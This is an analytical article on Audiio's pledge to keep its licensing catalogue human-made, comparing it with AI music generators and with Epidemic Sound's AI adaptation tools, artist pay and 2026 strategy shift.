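# Audiio's rejection of AI-generated music on its licensing platform

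## How music licensing platforms work and what AI generators changed

Audiio, a music licensing platform in Nashville, Tennessee, sells filmmakers, advertisers and online creators permission to use its catalogue of recordings in their work. On 30 March 2026 its chief executive, Joshua Read, wrote to customers that all music on Audiio "is, and will remain, Human Made". By then those customers could also get music from music generators, AI models that produce musical audio from a text, image or audio prompt. Google had released a new one five days earlier. Audiio's rival Epidemic Sound adapts human recordings with AI and has since announced plans for fully generated audio. Another rival, Artlist, sells generated music (tracks whose audio comes wholly or mostly from a generator) alongside its catalogue.

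What all three companies sell is permission, and the reason anyone has to buy it lies in copyright law.

### Two permissions for one track

Copyright law treats a recorded song as two works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Musical Works, Sound Recordings & Copyright* (2020) distinguishes the musical work, meaning the composition and any lyrics, from the sound recording, meaning one captured performance of it. A musical work's authors are its composers and lyricists, while a sound recording's authors are the performers, the record producers or both. The two works often have different owners. According to the entertainment lawyer Bernard Resnick, a music publisher usually controls the composition and a record label controls the recording.

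A filmmaker who wants a well-known ballad under a wedding video therefore needs permission from both the publisher and the label. This is true even if the music is faint or nothing on screen moves in time with it, because the rights cover any music that accompanies video, as the University of Oregon's *Synch Rights for Video and Music* explains. Permission to combine music with moving images is called a sync licence. Lawyers tend to use that term only for the composition and call the licence for the recording a "master use" licence, but platforms that grant both at once call the bundle a sync licence.

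US law sets no price for using a song in a video. A singer who wants to release a cover of a published song can take a compulsory licence at a rate that federal copyright judges set, and the songwriter cannot refuse. A video maker has to negotiate with the song's owner, who can decline or ask any price. A film studio can afford to do that, but for a long time the fees for a wedding film or a corporate presentation were too small to justify the paperwork. *Copyright and the Music Marketplace*, the Copyright Office's 2015 report, notes that income from such uses might not have covered the cost of licensing them.

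### From the musician to the finished video

Licensing platforms, also called libraries, avoid repeated negotiation by settling the terms once, in advance. Resnick points out that whoever controls both the composition and the recording can grant both permissions in a single document. A library therefore gathers music for which it can grant both, writes a standard licence, and sells that licence repeatedly. The Oregon chapter gives $30 for a three-minute cue as an example of the price a buyer has in mind. Subscription libraries charge a monthly or yearly fee instead of a price per track, and the customer downloads whatever the plan allows.

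For example, a composer writes a slow piano piece and records it at home. As songwriter and performer, she owns the rights to both the composition and the recording. A library's staff like the piece and sign a contract with her, and some libraries pay a fee at this point. A freelance filmmaker who subscribes to the library filters its catalogue for calm piano instrumentals, downloads her piece with a licence document, and uses it in a short documentary for a charity. The charity pays the filmmaker, who has already paid the library. The library pays the composer under her contract, and she may never learn that the charity exists. If a television station later broadcasts the film, she may also earn a performance royalty, which a collecting society gathers from broadcasters and passes on.

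Libraries differ most in the terms of that contract. Some own their recordings. Epidemic Sound, for example, buys the financial rights to its tracks for an upfront payment and half of any streaming revenue, according to its *Artist FAQ*. Others license music from musicians and pay them a share of the revenue, which varies widely. Maps Music passes $60 of a $100 licence fee to an independent musician, while Audiosocket passes on $25 under the non-exclusive terms in *Join the Family*. Winamp, better known for its media player, pays half of net revenue, including client subscriptions.

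Subscriptions complicate revenue sharing because the fee isn't tied to any one track. A customer who pays $199 a year and uses fifty tracks has paid about $4 for each, before the library takes its share, and the library needs a rule for dividing the money among musicians. Under revenue sharing, a musician's income rises and falls with the library's subscriber numbers, whereas a musician who sold a track outright keeps the fee even if nobody uses it, and the library bears the risk. The owner of a recording may also remix it or build new works from it. This right mattered little until recently, but it lets a library that owns its catalogue use AI tools on it more freely than one that must ask each musician for permission.

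### Audiio's business

Audiio was founded in 2018 and has 16 employees, according to its company listing on Built In. It first supplied songs to advertising agencies for brands such as Nike, Netflix and Toyota. At the start of 2020 it turned to independent filmmakers, offering music from about 250 artists and composers, with unlimited downloads for life at an introductory price of $199, according to No Film School's *This New Music Licensing Platform Offers $199 Lifetime Subscriptions*. Both pages name Clay Jones, a former Universal Music Group artist, as a founder. Read also signs the 2026 letter as founder, while Audiio's *Helping Filmmakers Discover Rising Artists* credits the founding only to a group of "industry friends". Read says the company's community now includes more than 100,000 filmmakers and 1,000 independent musicians.

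In June 2025 Audiio charged $14.99 a month for its Creator plan, which covers a customer's own social media and podcasts but no client work. Audiio Pro cost $199 a year and covers work for clients with up to 100 employees. A single payment of $499 bought a lifetime membership with the same limit on client size. Full broadcast television, subscription streaming services and cinema releases needed a separate licence. Pro had covered all three when it launched in April 2021, also at $199, according to CineD's *Audiio Pro Launched* (2021). The Pro+ plan lifts the limit on client size for freelancers who work alone.

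Audiio's licence covers both the recording and the composition. It applies worldwide and continues after the subscription ends, so a film made during the subscription stays licensed after the filmmaker cancels. Because the licence is non-exclusive, any number of other customers may use the same song.

Audiio's terms describe its music as the property of "Audiio LLC and the artists we represent", and the artists seem to own much more of it than the company does. Audiio recruits from publishers, labels and independent musicians. In July 2023 it added Audiio Originals, a line of new music made with producers, which opened with a little over 20 songs, according to *Audiio Launches 'Originals'* (Houstons, 2023). By comparison, Audiio says it adds 50 to 100 songs to the whole catalogue every week.

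Audiio does not disclose what it pays its musicians. Its licence terms, FAQ and announcements include no upfront fee, percentage or rule for dividing subscription income, so it is unclear whether the company shares revenue as Maps Music or Winamp does. In its post introducing Pro+, Audiio argues that artists deserve fair compensation and says this is why it still restricts some licences for agencies, production companies and larger teams.

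### How a generator turns a prompt into audio

A music generator makes audio from scratch, without a composer to sign or a catalogue to search. This is difficult mostly because digital audio is stored as a very long list of numbers. At CD quality, one second takes 44,100 measurements for each of the two stereo channels, so a three-minute track contains nearly 16 million. That is far too many for a model to produce one by one while keeping the song's structure, such as bringing the chorus back at the right time.

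Developers therefore first train a compressor made of two neural networks. One converts a recording into a much shorter sequence of codes, perhaps a few dozen per second, and the other (the decoder) turns codes back into sound. The generator works only on the codes.

Many generators then use a method called diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to the codes of a real recording and has a network estimate that noise, using a description of the recording such as "slow solo piano, melancholy". After a very large number of these exercises, the network can recover music from heavy noise, and the description affects what it recovers. To make a new track, the software starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the user's prompt in place of the description. Each pass removes some noise and leaves codes a little closer to music that fits the prompt. The decoder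 turns the result into audio. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different track each time.

Other generators work more like chatbots, predicting each code from the ones before it. Some models combine the two approaches. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, can help a diffusion model keep a theme going over several minutes. AI Watch (2026), an anonymous technology site, credits this combination for the six-minute tracks of a model that Stability AI released in May 2026. Either way, the generator produces the composition and the recording together in one file, without a score or a performance.

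### What the generators of 2026 offer

Google's Lyria 3, released in February 2026, made 30-second tracks. On 25 March, Google added Lyria 3 Pro, which makes tracks of up to three minutes and lets users request specific intros, verses, choruses and bridges, according to the company's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026). The tracks can include singing. Neowin's *Google introduces Lyria 3 Pro music generation model* reported that Lyria writes lyrics from the prompt if the user supplies none, and that users can control style, vocals and tempo.

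Google's three-minute tracks were not the longest available. The start-up Suno had offered tracks of up to eight minutes since May 2025, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm. Google's advantage was its reach. It aimed the model at people who make videos, and in *Lyria 3 Pro* it recommends the model for vlogs, podcasts and tutorials. Google also built the model into its video-making app, Google Vids, where a user can add custom music to a marketing video without going to a music library. Other businesses can use the model through Google's cloud service, and Artlist is among those that do. PetaPixel's *Audiio Loudly Rejects AI-Generated Music in Lieu of 'Human Made'* describes Read's letter as an apparent response to this launch, though the article misspells the model as "Lyra" and the letter names no product. PetaPixel discloses that Audiio sponsors its YouTube channel.

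Suno released its v6 models on 9 September 2026. A user can now describe a change to one section of a song in plain language without altering the rest. Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) gives the example of asking for a gospel choir to sing the chorus. This matters for commissioned video, where a client may want to change only the last twenty seconds of the music. The models also accept images and video as prompts, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), so a filmmaker can in principle submit footage and ask for music to match. Results are ready to play within seconds, and the smallest of the three models is free, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. Suno limits how many songs its subscribers can download each month.

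Udio, another well-known generator, has left this market. When it settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group in October 2025, it agreed to keep users' tracks inside its app, which makes them useless to filmmakers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) described subscribers' anger at losing the download button. In May 2026, Udio was still planning to keep tracks inside the app in its next product, according to Unchained Music's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez Says AI Music's Future Is Quality, Not Volume* (2026).

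### Why licensing libraries are exposed first

A director who wants a particular hit recording cannot get it from an AI generator. Axios reports that Suno blocks prompts that ask for the likeness of a known artist or song, and Google says that Lyria takes an artist's name only as broad inspiration. These limits matter very little to a music library's usual customer. The buyer in the Oregon chapter is making her first documentary and wants "an air of mystery". In the Pro+ post, Audiio lists its subscribers' everyday jobs: a short documentary for a nonprofit, a mid-size corporate film, and an internal company piece.

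People with jobs like these often search for music without an artist in mind. Audiio's catalogue has had filters for genre, mood, instruments, energy level and the presence of lyrics since its launch in 2020. Selecting calm, piano and instrumental supplies most of what a user would write in a prompt for an AI generator. The library returns the closest existing tracks, while a generator makes a new track from the same description and can make another if the first is wrong.

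Audiio denies that its music is interchangeable or sounds like generic stock, and describes the catalogue as a curated collection by "real touring artists". Some subscribers no doubt choose it for that reason, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how many, because a subscriber pays the same $199 a year whichever artists' music they use in a film.

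## What Audiio announced and its case for a human-only catalogue

In an email of 30 March, Joshua Read begins by praising AI, writing that it can help people move faster, explore ideas and take friction out of creative work, and that Audiio will keep using technology "constantly". But Read objects to generative AI as a source of music, arguing that it can imitate a style and mimic patterns but cannot supply the "lived experience, emotional truth, and human perspective" that makes a good project great. For that reason, Read says, all music on Audiio is human-made and will stay that way.

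Read then tells customers that Audiio is using AI detection software to "help ensure" that people made every track on the platform, and promises that they can therefore license music knowing it is "original and safe". "Help ensure" is weaker than a guarantee, but Read does not hedge the promise of originality and safety, which depends on the tracks being human-made. Even proof that a person made a track would not show that it is original, because people can plagiarise melodies too.

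The numbers in the letter are Audiio's own, and Read does not specify how many of the 100,000 filmmakers pay. Read also says Audiio adds more new artists and composers every month than most of its competitors add in a year. But Audiio grew from about 250 artists and composers at the start of 2020 to the 1,000 musicians in the letter, an average of roughly ten a month. At that pace, the claim is true only if most competitors sign fewer than ten a year. Recruitment may have sped up recently, or the 1,000 may leave out artists who came through labels, but Read gives no monthly figure to check.

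### The AI that Audiio already uses

In the autumn before the letter, Audiio released several AI tools of the kind Read approves of. In September 2025, Audiio (2025) launched Elements 2.0, which uses models from the company AudioShake to split a finished track into stems, the separate layers of a recording such as vocals, drums or bass. An editor can use it to remove the vocals while someone on screen is talking. Audiio already had Hans AI, which searches the catalogue from a plain-language description, and LinkMatch, which takes a YouTube or Spotify link to a song and returns similar tracks. In October, Audiio (2025) upgraded LinkMatch to match a single section of a song, such as the intro. All of these tools find or separate existing recordings, and none of them composes music.

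LinkMatch is slightly at odds with the letter, though. Audiio recommends it for replacing temp songs, the placeholder music an editor uses while cutting a film, and for clients who want something that "sounds like" a song they know. Customers who use it that way want music that resembles an existing song, and Read concedes that a generator can produce resemblance.

### What PetaPixel added

PetaPixel, the photography news site whose YouTube channel Audiio sponsors, reported the letter the same day and made it sound stricter than it is. The article paraphrases Read as saying that generative AI has no place in the creation of music. Read's letter describes what generative AI lacks and what Audiio will offer, but never tells musicians not to use it. PetaPixel's version would rule out asking a chatbot for twenty chord progressions, picking one, and then writing and recording a song over it. The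 letter might allow this, since "explore ideas" is on its list of things AI is good for.

PetaPixel's guess that Google's Lyria 3 Pro prompted the letter is reasonable. Google (2026) told users of its video app that they could write a prompt "instead of having to search for the perfect track", and Audiio sells a searchable catalogue. Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound rival Artlist now lets its users generate 3-minute AI tracks* also describes Google as positioning the model against production music services. But Read names no company and complains only of "others in our space", which fits a licensing rival better than Google. Artlist (2026) launched generated music on 26 March, four days before the letter. Read may have had either company in mind, or the letter may have been in preparation for longer than four days.

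### What Read left out

Read never defines "human-made", and the phrase "crafted by human hands" doesn't define it either. The law firm CMS points out that software already corrects singers' pitch, stretches recordings in time and isolates vocals. Audiio presumably accepts songs processed in these ways. A musician who generates a whole song with AI and then replays every part on real instruments is a harder case, because a person would have made the recording but none of the composition.

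The letter also omits the name of the detector, the score at which a track fails, and what happens after that, including whether Audiio removes the track or withholds money, and who hears an appeal from a musician whose own recording fails. Read mentions no outside audit either, so customers have only Audiio's word that the checks work. Some companies publish more detail. SubmitHub, which sends musicians' tracks to curators, states in *What is your policy on AI Music?* that it turns away tracks its detector scores at 85% or higher for being fully AI. According to Traxsource's *The AI policy and Labeling*, the music store works with two detection companies, removes fully generated tracks, labels AI-assisted ones and gives the rest a "Human-Made" tag.

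The licence terms Audiio had in place with its customers in June 2025 were no more specific, and contain nothing about generated music, detection or AI training. In them, Audiio warrants that a customer's use of the music will not violate anyone else's rights, but a generated track would not necessarily breach that warranty. Another clause makes the licence the entire agreement between the two sides and overrides earlier understandings. Under terms like these, a filmmaker who discovered a generated track in the catalogue might struggle to hold Audiio contractually to what it said in the letter.

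For musicians, the most important omission is probably AI training. Under the 2025 terms, a customer may use a song only in a production, and Audiio reserves all other rights. A customer who fed downloads into a music generator would therefore be acting outside the licence. Whether Audiio itself may sell recordings as training data depends on its contracts with musicians, labels and publishers. There is a market for such data. SourceAudio (2026), another platform that licenses music to film and television, also licenses music for AI training, and in February it agreed to let artists at the music distributor Symphonic opt in.

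When a label agrees to such a deal, the musicians on the recordings may not have agreed. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) describes a campaign by the American Federation of Musicians, a union, which in October called on the major record labels to get musicians' consent before licensing their performances to AI companies, and to credit and pay them. Audiio also gets some of its music from labels. A library could exclude every generated track from its catalogue and still supply recordings that improve the generators. Nothing indicates that Audiio sells recordings for training, but Read does not rule it out.

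### Audiio Voices

In December 2025, less than four months before the letter, Audiio released Voices, an AI product that does part of a human performer's job. Users upload a recording of a script and pick one of more than 24 voices, which Audiio modelled on professional voice actors. The software returns the same reading in the chosen voice, with the user's timing and delivery. PetaPixel's *Audiio ‘Voices’ Can Transform Your Voiceovers Into 24 Distinct Styles* (2025) reports Audiio's advice that users record the script in the style, energy and accent they want back. Subscribers to the Pro+ plan get one hour of Voices a month.

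According to PetaPixel, Audiio worked with human artists on the tool and compensated them. Audiio's launch post and press release don't give the amount or terms. Epidemic Sound, which has a similar product, says it pays each voice artist a fixed fee for the recording session, plus a share of an annual bonus pool that depends on how popular the voice is with customers.

Audiio also told PetaPixel that it does not intend Voices to replace voice actors. It describes the tool as a way for clients to hear roughly how a film will sound before casting, and as a help to individual creators who could never have hired an actor. Its marketing goes further. In the launch post, Read promises professional-quality voiceovers "without hiring costs", and the press release lists hiring talent among the barriers that Voices removes (Audiio, 2025). Both recommend it for short films and reels as well as for rough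 cuts. A hobbyist who uses it to narrate a reel probably takes no work from an actor, but an agency that leaves the mock-up narration in the final advert may well do so.

Voices does not break the promise in the letter, which covers only music, but it is less clear whether it fits the reason for that promise. Audiio's best argument is that the performance is still human, because the user decides where to pause and which word to stress. In ordinary text-to-speech, software makes those choices. In its post on Pro+, Audiio tells filmmakers, "Your voice carries intention AI can't fake", and Read later argued much the same about music.

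But the same technique works on singing. Suppose a songwriter with a thin voice records a demo, and software converts it into the voice of a consenting, paid soprano. The timing, emotion and delivery all come from the songwriter. If Voices keeps "the human performance at the center", as Audiio claims, then so does this song, and Audiio should accept it as human-made. If Audiio would reject the song, it needs another reason for selling the narration. Nothing in the letter indicates whether Audiio would accept it.

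### The argument from lived experience

Read's central claim is that generated music lacks lived experience. This could mean that someone who has grieved writes and plays differently, and that an audience hears the difference without knowing who made the music. It could also mean that a song about grief is worth more if somebody actually grieved, just as a letter from a friend is worth more than an identical one from a stranger.

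As a claim about sound, Read's argument is hard to reconcile with how generators learn. Developers train them on recordings by people, and those recordings contain whatever grief sounds like. A slow tempo, a crack in the voice and a pause before the last line are all patterns, and Read grants that AI can mimic patterns. The claim holds only if something else in the audio moves listeners and training does not capture it. Such a quality may exist, but Read does not suggest what it might be.

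A further difficulty is that a composer who sells to a library usually finishes the piece before the film exists, whereas a composer hired for a film can watch the footage and respond to it. The library composer's experience shaped the music, but she wasn't thinking of the particular charity or wedding in the film. The filmmaker decides that a piano piece suits the scene, and uses the same judgement when choosing among ten generated pieces. A project with generated music therefore still has some of the "human perspective" that Read wants.

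The claim about origin doesn't depend on anyone hearing a difference, so a listening test could not refute it. In licensing, though, few people are in a position to care about the origin. Audiio's 2025 terms make crediting the artist optional, and the audience for a corporate film is unlikely to find out who wrote the music. The filmmaker does know, and may prefer to spend money on musicians' work. That is a good reason to subscribe, but it gives no reason to expect a better film.

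### Reasons from other platforms

Other companies that refuse generated music rely less on arguments about what anyone can hear. Bandcamp, a store where fans buy directly from musicians, announced its ban in January 2026. MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound* quotes a statement in which Bandcamp calls musicians "vital members of our communities" and says its purpose is to help them keep making music. Someone could agree with this argument and still think that generated songs sound fine. The argument suits Bandcamp better than Audiio, because Bandcamp's customers often know whom they are supporting, but a licensing fee can also keep a musician working.

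Bridge.audio, a platform where artists and labels offer music to film and advertising buyers, explains the economics. In *Human First*, Cramer warns that an unlimited supply of generated tracks could dilute royalties and make working artists harder to find. Suppose a library shares $100,000 of its revenue each month among the people who supply its music, in proportion to downloads. If generated tracks account for a fifth of downloads, musicians lose $20,000 a month even if the library's income doesn't fall. Music also gets harder to find, because one person with a generator could make as many songs in an afternoon as Audiio adds in a week.

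The licensing company Steam Music already has plenty of music to choose from. Its *AI Policy Statement* describes an overwhelming number of submissions from talented people, often more than the company can take on. For a library in that position, generated submissions mostly give staff more to sort through, though the extra tracks might be worth the trouble if music were scarce. This is a good argument against accepting generated tracks from outside, but a much weaker one against giving customers a generator of their own, as Artlist does, because a filmmaker who needs 47 seconds of music with a lift when the logo appears may not find it in any catalogue.

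Cramer also raises the issue of consent. Many generators exist only because of human-made music, and a library that sells their output makes musicians compete with software that may have learned from their own recordings. This complaint is strong against a developer that took recordings without asking, but much weaker if the developer trained only on work whose performers agreed and were paid. Cramer's policy also forbids anyone to train AI models on music that Bridge.audio hosts, an assurance that Read's letter does not give.

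Steam Music also objects that the ownership of generated tracks is uncertain. Audiosocket's *Do you accept AI generated music?* gives a similar reason, saying that the company represents only tracks whose rights it can fully confirm and protect. Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) describes the difficulty for music supervisors, who choose and clear music for films and television, as logistical, contractual and perhaps above all a matter of what they can insure. A rule that covers a whole catalogue could spare these buyers from investigating each track, but only if they can trust it. FlowingData's *Bandcamp bans generative AI music* (2026), which welcomes Bandcamp's policy, expects fans to find it increasingly hard to tell whether a human made a song.

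The best case for a human-only catalogue therefore rests on musicians' income, crowded catalogues and consent, and differs slightly from the one Read made. Those arguments would hold even if no listener could tell generated music from human-made music. Read tells musicians "we are standing with you" but does not mention what Audiio pays them.

### Audiio's commercial motive

PetaPixel observes that generated music threatens the core business of licensing platforms, and considers this a likely reason for Audiio's stance. It probably is one, but a claim that benefits Audiio can still be true. Google and Artlist make money if customers believe that generated music is good enough for professional work, so comparing the companies' incentives won't show which side is right. Read's praise of human expression is almost worthless as evidence that audiences can hear it, because Audiio's interest gave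 Read a reason to praise it either way.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the decision either. Artlist faced the same threat in the same week and responded by selling generated music.

The motive matters more for the words "will remain", because they are a prediction about Audiio's own behaviour and a company's incentives are good evidence of what it will do. But incentives change. Late in 2025 Epidemic Sound declared that its commitment "remains to music made by real artists", a statement PetaPixel likened to Read's. Epidemic Sound has since announced plans for fully AI-generated audio. Read's promise includes no penalty if Audiio does the same, and under the 2025 terms Audiio can change its contract with customers just by posting a new version on its website.

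## Epidemic Sound and the case for adapting human music with AI

PetaPixel's article on Read's letter also reported that Epidemic Sound, a much larger licensing company in Stockholm, had already taken "a similar stance". That was a fair description of the two catalogues in March 2026. According to Epidemic Sound's *Origin of our music*, as it stood eleven days before the letter, the platform had only human-created music and no AI-generated music.

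But Epidemic was describing its present catalogue, whereas Read promised that Audiio's music "will remain" human-made. Epidemic had also been selling Adapt, an AI tool that changes musicians' recordings to suit a customer's video, and Audiio offered no such tool. PetaPixel compared Read's words with Epidemic's commitment to "music made by real artists", which comes from the press release that launched Adapt (Epidemic Sound, 2025).

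### How Epidemic rewrote its commitments

Epidemic publishes its AI principles in *Our commitments to artists and content creators in the AI paradigm*. In June 2025, these principles allowed for generated music. Under the heading "AI music must provide another revenue stream for artists", Epidemic wrote that "if we choose to explore an AI music offering", it would make artists' pay a core part of the work. It also promised its artists that technology would never replace them.

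By June 2026, Epidemic Sound had removed both passages. It kept the heading about AI music and revenue, but under it the company now commits to "music made by real artists" and to rewarding human creativity "appropriately". Epidemic was already using this wording on its help page on 19 March, a month before it announced any plans for generated audio.

Neither version bans generated music, though the new one sounds stricter because it no longer mentions a possible AI music offering. In both, Epidemic calls working with human artists its "primary focus", so it could stay committed to music by real artists and sell other music too.

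Epidemic may have changed the passage on pay simply because it created a bonus for adapted tracks in September 2025 and thought the old "if" was out of date. That doesn't explain why it dropped the promise to artists. Epidemic still writes that technology can never replace human creativity, but this is a much easier promise to keep. Human creativity would survive even if a generator put three composers out of work and a fourth wrote its prompts.

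### What Adapt does to a recording

A customer using Adapt starts from a track in Epidemic Sound's catalogue. When the tool launched on 17 September 2025, customers could lengthen or shorten the track, remove or rearrange its sections, and change its mood and instruments. The company said they could then publish the result as safely as any other Epidemic track. Adapt was then in Labs, the part of the site for experimental tools, where Epidemic Sound warned that its new AI model "may produce unexpected results".

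On 6 November, Epidemic Sound (2025) added control over individual stems. Customers could now change the drums without changing the melody, mute the bass, or combine stems from several adaptations. They could also add a stem that the original track lacked. Epidemic gives the example of adding subtle, festive drums to a gentle piano piece for a holiday video.

Epidemic Sound (2026) moved Adapt into its main platform on 4 March, less than four weeks before Audiio's letter. The company says this version follows written requests more closely. It also lets customers switch between versions of a stem while building the final track, and keeps a history of their adaptations.

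Suppose an editor has a 70-second charity film and a three-minute piano piece. She uses Adapt to cut the piece to length and move its quietest section under an interview. So far the audience hears only what the pianist played. She then asks for soft drums when the volunteers appear, tries two versions and keeps one. The piano recording contains no drums, so they must come from somewhere else. Epidemic doesn't explain where, but its AI model most likely generates them.

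In August 2026 Epidemic Sound still maintained that it used AI to edit tracks "but not to generate new music". The same article describes AI music as audio that models generate from a user's text prompt, and an editor who types a request for drums seems to be using such a model. Epidemic's claim is reasonable for whole tracks but doubtful for individual layers, whether or not a piano piece with AI drums still counts as human-made. Audiio's Elements 2.0 avoids the problem because it adds no layers.

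Oscar Höglund, then Epidemic's chief executive, said that customers always know whether a soundtrack is AI-assisted or human-created, according to Tech.eu's *Epidemic Sound launches Studio, an AI tool that auto-soundtracks creator videos* (2025). Such labels help a filmmaker whose client forbids AI. Customers who use Adapt hardly need a label, since they requested the change themselves, but their clients and audiences find out only if the customers tell them.

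### Studio and Voices

Epidemic released Studio, its other main tool for soundtracks, on 11 November 2025. The customer uploads a video, and the software analyses it, chooses music and sound effects from the catalogue, and lines them up with the action. For example, the sound of breaking glass plays when a vase hits the floor. The customer can then try alternatives and move the draft into an ordinary editing program. Studio doesn't generate music, despite the headline of Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound unveils AI ‘Studio’ tool to generate video soundtracks*.

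Höglund told Tech.eu that finding and fitting music for a video of one to three minutes can take up to five hours. Studio does part of the work that an editor or a music supervisor would otherwise do, while musicians still supply the music. Epidemic Sound intends Studio to become its core interface and announced on 7 April 2026 that it would build more of its tools into Studio in the coming months. A customer might eventually go from a silent video to a soundtrack of adapted tracks without searching the catalogue.

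Epidemic goes further with speech. Audiio's customers record a script themselves, but Epidemic's product, also called Voices, generates both the voice and the performance from a script the customer types. It therefore fails Audiio's standard of keeping a human performance at the centre. Epidemic was already selling this wholly generated speech while it described its music as entirely human.

### What the musicians receive

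Epidemic publishes far more about pay than Audiio does. In early 2025 it paid a fixed fee of $1,775 to $8,000 per track, depending on the track's complexity, customer demand, and the artist's role and skills, according to Epidemic Sound's *How we work with artists*. Artists received the fee before the track went on sale, and Epidemic did not deduct it from later royalties. The range was $1,500 to $8,000 in 2023, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound has courted controversy over its ‘buy-out deals’*, and $2,000 to $8,000 by early 2026, according to Epidemic Sound's *Make a living in music*.

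Epidemic Sound's *Frequently asked questions* explains that artists sell the company the financial rights to their tracks and have to leave any collecting society they belong to. A composer whose piano piece ends up on television therefore can't collect a performance royalty through a society, as she might with another library. Epidemic says its artists earn over $60,000 a year on average. It doesn't give a median, and a few very high earners could raise the average well above what most artists make.

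On top of the fees and royalties, Epidemic pays an annual Soundtrack Bonus, divided according to each track's popularity with customers. When it launched Adapt, Epidemic said this bonus would rise from $3.7 million to $4.2 million in 2026. (Elsewhere it gives the 2025 bonus as 35 million Swedish kronor, or about $3.5 million. The difference is probably due to the exchange rate.) It also created a separate pool of about $1 million a year for artists whose tracks customers adapt. Epidemic advertised the two changes as a 43% increase in bonuses, but about two thirds of the new money is in the adaptation pool.

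Epidemic divides that pool by how often customers download each artist's adapted tracks. Höglund described this as rewarding artists "every time their tracks are used", which is true only in a limited sense, because the pool has a fixed size and the payment per download falls as Adapt becomes more popular. Each adapted download would be worth $2 to the artists if there were 500,000 in a year, but only 20 cents if there were five million. Epidemic could enlarge the pool, as it has enlarged the Soundtrack Bonus almost every year, but it has not tied the pool to usage or revenue. A pool of $1 million equals about half a percent of the SEK 1,828 million in revenue that the parent company, now called Epidemic Group (2026), reported for 2025.

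Artists can opt out of having their tracks adapted, but this is weaker than an opt-in because artists who do nothing are included. Epidemic describes the opt-out as applying to features like Adapt and does not mention training. It trained Adapt on its own catalogue and on music it had licensed, so a drummer could stop customers from altering her tracks even though those tracks had been used to train the model.

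When a customer adds drums to a piano piece, the pool pays the pianist but not the drummers whose recordings were used to train the model to make the part, unless customers adapt their tracks too.

### The argument from ownership

Epidemic's best argument for adaptation is that it owns the rights to its more than 55,000 tracks, so it can permit adaptations of any of them without asking a publisher, a label and a musician each time. It can also license the adapted version to the customer, and it knows whom to pay because every adaptation starts from a particular artist's track.

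Audiio seems to own little of its music, so it would need the owners' permission before offering something like Adapt. This may partly explain why it stopped at separating stems. Audiio also gives up less by refusing to generate music than Epidemic would, because Epidemic has a large catalogue it can train on.

Adaptation could also benefit musicians. A filmmaker who likes a piano piece but finds it too long and sparse might otherwise use a generator, and the pianist would earn nothing. If Adapt makes the piece usable, the pianist gets a share of the bonuses and perhaps some new listeners on streaming services. Ooyy, an artist who has worked with Epidemic for eight years, said in the launch release that Adapt would help the music "reach more people in new ways". Epidemic chose that quotation, so it is poor evidence of what artists in general think. The argument still holds if Adapt mostly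 wins customers back from generators. But if customers use it to add drums to one track instead of licensing another that already has them, one Epidemic artist gains at another's expense.

The ownership argument is less reassuring for artists. A musician who has kept her rights can refuse an adaptation, but an Epidemic artist has sold hers and depends on the opt-out that Epidemic offers. Epidemic has been buying music since 2009, so many of its tracks are older than Adapt. A composer who sold the rights to a track in 2015 is very unlikely to have considered AI adaptation when she set her price.

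Besides adapting its music, a company that owns 55,000 recordings could use them to train a generator without taking anyone's music off the internet. Epidemic began making a similar argument three weeks after Audiio's letter.

### The change of strategy in 2026

On 21 April, Epidemic Sound (2026) announced that it would expand from a music catalogue into a platform for making videos and adverts. The platform would offer human-created music, AI adaptations of that music "and, over time, fully generated audio". Sara Börsvik, the interim chief executive, argued that because Epidemic owns its catalogue, it can combine human music with AI in a way that protects artists and customers.

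Epidemic gave no date for the generated audio and didn't say it would be music. It could be sound effects, which the company also sells. Börsvik was even vaguer in *Building the next chapter of creativity*, where she wrote of "new forms of generated sound". But both texts place it last in a range, after human music and adapted music, so generated music is the most natural reading.

Epidemic's case for Adapt depends on each adapted track starting from one artist's recording, so that the company can pay that artist. A fully generated track has no such recording behind it, so the rule for the adaptation pool would give nobody a share. Epidemic would need another rule, such as dividing a sum among everyone whose music trained the model. It could not base that rule on its payments to voice actors, because each voice comes from an identifiable actor, whereas a generated song could draw on thousands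 of recordings. The 2025 commitments had promised a new pay model for this situation. The April announcement offers "fair compensation" and a "more demand-driven model" for working with artists but explains neither. By July, Epidemic had stopped accepting applications from new artists. It gave no reason, and closing applications does not show that it was commissioning less music from its existing artists.

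Börsvik proposed a restructuring affecting around 150 roles. She said an AI-driven market required structural changes and warned that companies slow to adapt risked becoming irrelevant. Epidemic's finances were probably a factor too, since they gave it a reason to cut costs even if AI had not changed how its staff worked. Revenue fell 5% in 2025, although it grew 3% after removing the effect of exchange rates, and the adjusted operating margin before depreciation went from 8% to minus 3%. Epidemic Group attributed the weaker margin to deliberate investment in products and AI.

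In the first half of 2026, Epidemic's revenue rose 10% at constant exchange rates and its margin recovered to 10%. It did this with a human-made catalogue and AI tools for searching and adapting it, before announcing any generated music product. Epidemic doesn't report how much of the growth came from Adapt or Studio, so it is unclear from the figures whether adaptation pays for itself. But the company seems not to have needed generated tracks to start growing again.

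The change of direction began before April. In 2025 Epidemic Sound nominated one of its founders, Hjalmar Winbladh, as chair to speed up growth driven by AI. Höglund stepped down as chief executive in early 2026 after 18 years, according to Epidemic Sound's *Co-Founder Oscar Höglund steps down as CEO*. His departure does not seem to explain the new plan, although at the launch of Adapt he had contrasted Epidemic with companies that "flood the market with AI-generated tracks". He joined the board, and the April announcement quotes him in support of the plan. In it he says that AI will enhance human creativity and never replace it, as he had said about Adapt.

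Much of what Epidemic did next had little to do with composing music. The April plan included AI tools for drafting videos and the expansion of Plenty Labs, a recently acquired business that helps marketers make adverts. In June, Epidemic launched Soundproof, which checks brands' videos for music they have not properly licensed (Epidemic Sound, 2026). In July it bought Blenda Labs, a Stockholm company that makes animation and video with AI under human direction. Blenda's customers include the producer of *Laban the Little Ghost*, according to The Drop's *Epidemic adds video capability with Blenda Labs acquisition* (2026).

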